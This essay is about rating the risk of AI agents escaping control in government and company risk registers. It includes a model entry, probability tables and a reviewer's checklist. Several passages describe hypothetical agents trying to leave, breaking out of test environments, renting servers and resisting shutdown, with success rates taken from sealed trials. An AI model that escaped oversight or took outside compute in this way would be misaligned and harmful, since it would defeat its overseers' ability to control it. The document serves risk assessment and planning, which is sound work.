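The register shows that a government can put a probability on an event before it happens. It rates a total failure of the electricity network, which Britain has never had, as catastrophic but unlikely. It gives a likelihood score of 4 to "disease X", a pandemic caused by a pathogen that nobody has identified yet. But officials have more evidence for these scores than anyone has for loss of control, because they can study earlier pandemics and blackouts abroad, such as the one in Spain and Portugal in 2025.

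The bands are also clearer than words. The guide describes the 5 to 25 per cent likelihood of disease X as "High". Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the same band for a cyberattack on data centres but calls it "highly unlikely". Someone who read only the words would think the pandemic was much more likely than the attack.

The hypothetical developer can convert the results of its five-step risk model to this scale.

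| Yearly probability | Over two years | Over five years | Five-year score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 (lower end of the range) | 0.006% | 0.015% | 1 |
| 0.00036 (product of the best guesses) | 0.07% | 0.18% | 1 |
| 0.001 (average) | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2 |
| 0.004 (upper end of the range) | 0.8% | 2% | 3 |

The range covers three bands, so a single score would hide most of the uncertainty. The two-year period seems the better fit, though the choice isn't obvious. An escape might not involve anyone who wants to cause harm, but an agent can look for a way round safeguards as an attacker would, and developers replace their models every few months.

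These scores are for one developer, but a national register has to cover all of them. If twenty comparable developers each had the average probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be up to about 2 per cent a year, or nearly 10 per cent over five years, which scores 4, the same as disease X. A company and a government could therefore enter very different scores even if they agreed on how risky the agents are.

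Any reasonable worst case depends on which extremes officials exclude. Before Covid-19, they based the worst case for a pandemic on influenza, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). They have since broadened their approach to include all five routes by which a disease can spread. Officials could make a similar mistake with AI agents by excluding the $10 trillion escape as too extreme, and so planning only for agents that staff can shut down within a few days.

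### AI as a chronic risk

The register's matrix contains only acute risks, which are separate events that call for an emergency response. Chronic risks are continuous challenges that gradually damage the economy, security or way of life. In 2023 the Cabinet Office left chronic risks out of the register to keep it usable for emergency planners, and said these risks needed a separate process. In July 2025 that process produced the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers AI and 25 other risks. The 2025 register also referred to AI as a chronic risk.

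The analysis does not score the likelihood of chronic risks because they are systemic and lasting, which makes "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments less effective". Instead, officials reviewed research, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another. The AI entry discusses biased decisions, job losses, disinformation, crime and the possible use of AI to design biological weapons, but does not mention loss of control.

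The guide to the July 2026 register still classifies AI as a chronic risk. It also describes how AI can worsen acute risks, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. Departments must show how chronic risks such as AI affect the acute risks they are responsible for. The guide does not describe loss of control as a new risk or as one of the most significant.

In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis did not say whether it would, but replied that a separate AI risk register, kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), includes them. The House of Lords Library notes that DSIT has had a Central AI Risk Function since 2023, which works with AISI to reduce the likelihood and impact of AI risks, including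 loss of control.

No public edition of DSIT's register is known, so outsiders can't see how it defines the scenarios or whether it gives them probabilities. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) published its first assessment of health risks in June 2026, with a reasonable worst case for each. DSIT could publish a similar document and leave out any details that would help an attacker.

Treating AI as a chronic risk makes sense for gradual harms. AI may not disrupt the job market on any particular day, and the probability that it has some effect on jobs is close to 100 per cent, so planners would learn very little from that figure. A discussion of causes and possible responses is more useful to them. The same applies to gradual loss of control.

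An AI escape fits the government's own definition of an acute risk because it would be a separate event that called for an emergency response. The matrix has no entry for an escape, so planners have no published worst case to prepare for and cannot compare it with a power failure. Officials also have no public score that they would have to reconsider after an incident such as the Hugging Face break-in.

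The chronic analysis may also go out of date before the UK government replaces it. The government calls it a "snapshot in time" and plans a new one before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. According to its AI entry, the computing power used to train models doubles every three to four months, a rate that would increase it 8- to 16-fold in a year.

The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes a study in which 64 experts used the UK's acute method to assess five AI threats to Australia, including unreliable actions by AI agents. The study shows that experts can complete such an assessment, but not that their probabilities are accurate.

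Two entries are probably best, one for gradual loss of control in the chronic analysis and one for escape in the matrix. The escape entry could cover several likelihood bands. Infosecurity Magazine reports a likelihood of 1 per cent to more than 25 per cent for a digital outage, so the register seems to allow wide ranges.

### A model entry

The developer's own entry could look like this. The contents are invented, and the probabilities come from the five-step model.

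| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | AI agents run outside anyone's control, regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and the harm reaches $10 trillion |
| Not included | Agents that staff shut down at ordinary cost; stolen models that obey the thief; gradual loss of control, which has its own entry |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| Probability range | 1 in 33,000 to 1 in 250 if errors in the five steps are independent; 1 in 670,000 to 1 in 11 if they are fully correlated |
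| Figure for decisions | 1 in 1,000, the average for independent errors; about 1 in 56 if they are fully correlated |
| Known omissions | Other ways out, such as through a supplier's systems, which would raise the figure |
| Confidence | Low, because three of the five steps depend mainly on judgement |
| Dissent | One specialist gave 1 in 10, because the tests may have missed the agents' full abilities. Another gave 1 in 100,000, because no agent has tried to keep running after its task ended |
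| Trigger | If the company cannot rule out that its agents could copy themselves to an outside server and keep running there, it withdraws their access to outside networks within one hour |
| Owner | The head of safety, by name |
| Reviewer | An outside evaluator who did not help to produce the estimate |
| Next revision | 31 March 2027, or within a week of a new model, a new permission, a failed shutdown rehearsal, or an agent reaching an outside system |

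The developer should also record where each probability came from and what could lower it.

| Step | Probability | Source | Measure that could lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent makes a determined attempt to leave | 0.3 | Judgement of staff and specialists, after reading reports of last year's 30 control incidents | Fewer permissions |
| It gets out and obtains computers | 0.2 | 12 escapes in 60 trials in a sealed copy of the company's systems | Stricter network limits |
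| Nobody can regain control at ordinary cost | 0.1 | In 3 of the 30 incidents, staff took more than a day to regain control | Shutdown rehearsals |
| The agents reach systems through which they could do enormous damage | 0.3 | Judgement of five specialists | Early warnings to banks and hosting companies |
| The harm reaches $10 trillion within the year | 0.2 | Judgement of economists and insurers | Nothing within the company's control |

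Only the second and third numbers come from counts, which are small and still require judgement. Twelve escapes in 60 trials give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 11 to 32 per cent, and the real systems may differ from the copy. The third number is weaker still, because taking more than a day to regain control is a much milder failure than losing control for good.

The last column contains the information missing from ten of the 17 American assessments. It also helps the developer set a budget. If shutdown rehearsals cut the third probability from 0.1 to 0.05, they halve the total risk, and the developer can compare their cost with that of another measure.

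"Low confidence" here means that new evidence could change the estimate a lot, and much of the range lies above the best guess. Readers can easily mistake it for "low probability", so the developer should record confidence and probability in separate fields.

In the UK system, each risk has a lead government department that must assess it and make sure plans exist. Panels of experts with independent chairs then review the assessments. The developer's entry likewise has a separate owner and reviewer. Naming an owner makes clear who must act when the trigger is met, and an outside reviewer has less reason to protect the original estimate.

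### The same risk entered as "low"

A poor entry for the same agents might read: "Loss of control. Likelihood: low. Impact: high. Mitigation: monitoring. Owner: AI team. Review: annual."

If an assessor records only that the risk of loss of control is "low", a reader can't tell whether that means 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, whether it covers a year or a decade, or whether it already allows for monitoring. The reader also can't tell whether "loss of control" includes minor breaches or only an escape.

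The difference becomes clearer after an incident. Suppose that in March an agent breaks out of its test environment and rents a server, but staff shut it down within hours. With the model entry, the owner knows to reconsider the second step. If they raise it from 0.2 to 0.4, the average doubles to about 1 in 500, and the expected harm rises from $10 billion to $20 billion. A $2 billion pause would then roughly break even if it removed just a tenth of the risk. The owner of the poor entry has nothing to recalculate, so they could write "low" again.

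Verbal ratings can change, as Anthropic's did in September 2026, but an outsider can't tell from such a change whether the risk has doubled or risen a hundredfold.

Some companies may prefer to write "low" for legal reasons. A document that gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe would be uncomfortable to explain in court, especially if one of the company's own specialists had said 1 in 10. The UK government keeps a full classified assessment and publishes a shorter one. As a partial solution, a developer could likewise give the full entry to its reviewer and regulator and publish a summary, which should still include the scenario, the period and the range. A court could still demand the full version, so some companies will probably continue to write as little as they can.

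A detailed entry also takes time, so it makes sense to reserve it for risks with a catastrophic worst case and little direct evidence. The developer doesn't need one for its customer data leak, because it has past cases and the loss is limited.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can find many faults without knowing the true probability.

| Fault | How to find it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A blank read as zero | The risk disappears from totals or drops to the bottom of a ranking | Enter a range, or rank the risk by severity until there is one |
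| A single figure without a range | The entry has no low and high values | Ask the owner for both and for the reasons behind them |
| An estimate left unchanged after a new model or incident | The last revision is older than the latest release or incident report | Require a new estimate, or a dated reason for keeping the old one |
| A number that belongs to a different event | The experts' question does not match the scenario | Ask the experts the right question |
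| Mixed periods or units | A five-year national figure appears in a company's one-year register | Convert it and state the assumptions |
| A safeguard counted twice | A step already allows for the safeguard, and the owner then reduces the total for it | Remove the second reduction |
| Missing dissent | The experts' original answers range more widely than the entry | Restore the outlying answers and their reasons |
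| A measure that matches no step | The entry lists "monitoring" but does not say what it prevents | Link it to a step or remove it |
| An owner who reviews their own entry | The same name appears in both fields | Appoint another reviewer |

The first fault can happen without anyone making a judgement. A spreadsheet that multiplies likelihood by impact usually treats an empty cell as zero, so a $10 trillion harm with no stated likelihood gets an expected cost of zero.

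Counting a safeguard twice can reverse a decision. Suppose the 0.1 probability of failing to regain control already reflects the staff's shutdown rehearsals. If the owner then halves the total because of those rehearsals, the best estimate falls just below the level at which a fully effective $2 billion pause becomes worthwhile.

An estimate can reasonably stay the same after a new model is released. The model might be more capable but also better behaved, and the two effects could roughly cancel. The owner should be able to explain this in a sentence. If an estimate has stayed the same through four new models and a dozen incidents, it's more likely that nobody has looked at it. The owner should also lower an estimate when the evidence supports it. In July 2026 the UK government removed disruption to Russian gas supplies from its register because the country had become less dependent on them,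 as Defence Online reports.

The developer can test the whole entry by giving a second assessor all the evidence but none of the probabilities, and asking for a new estimate. If the first estimate was 1 in 1,000 and the second is 1 in 2,000, the record is probably good enough for others to follow, though both estimates could still be wrong. If the second is 1 in 500,000, comparing the two assessments step by step will show where they disagree.

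Someone should also check the method itself from time to time. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* describes an outside review that the UK's Cabinet Office commissioned in January 2021 of the method behind its national risk assessment. A reviewer who finds the same fault in many entries should look at the form before blaming the people who filled it in. GAO did this when it reviewed the 17 American assessments, and its only recommendation concerned DHS's guidance and template.
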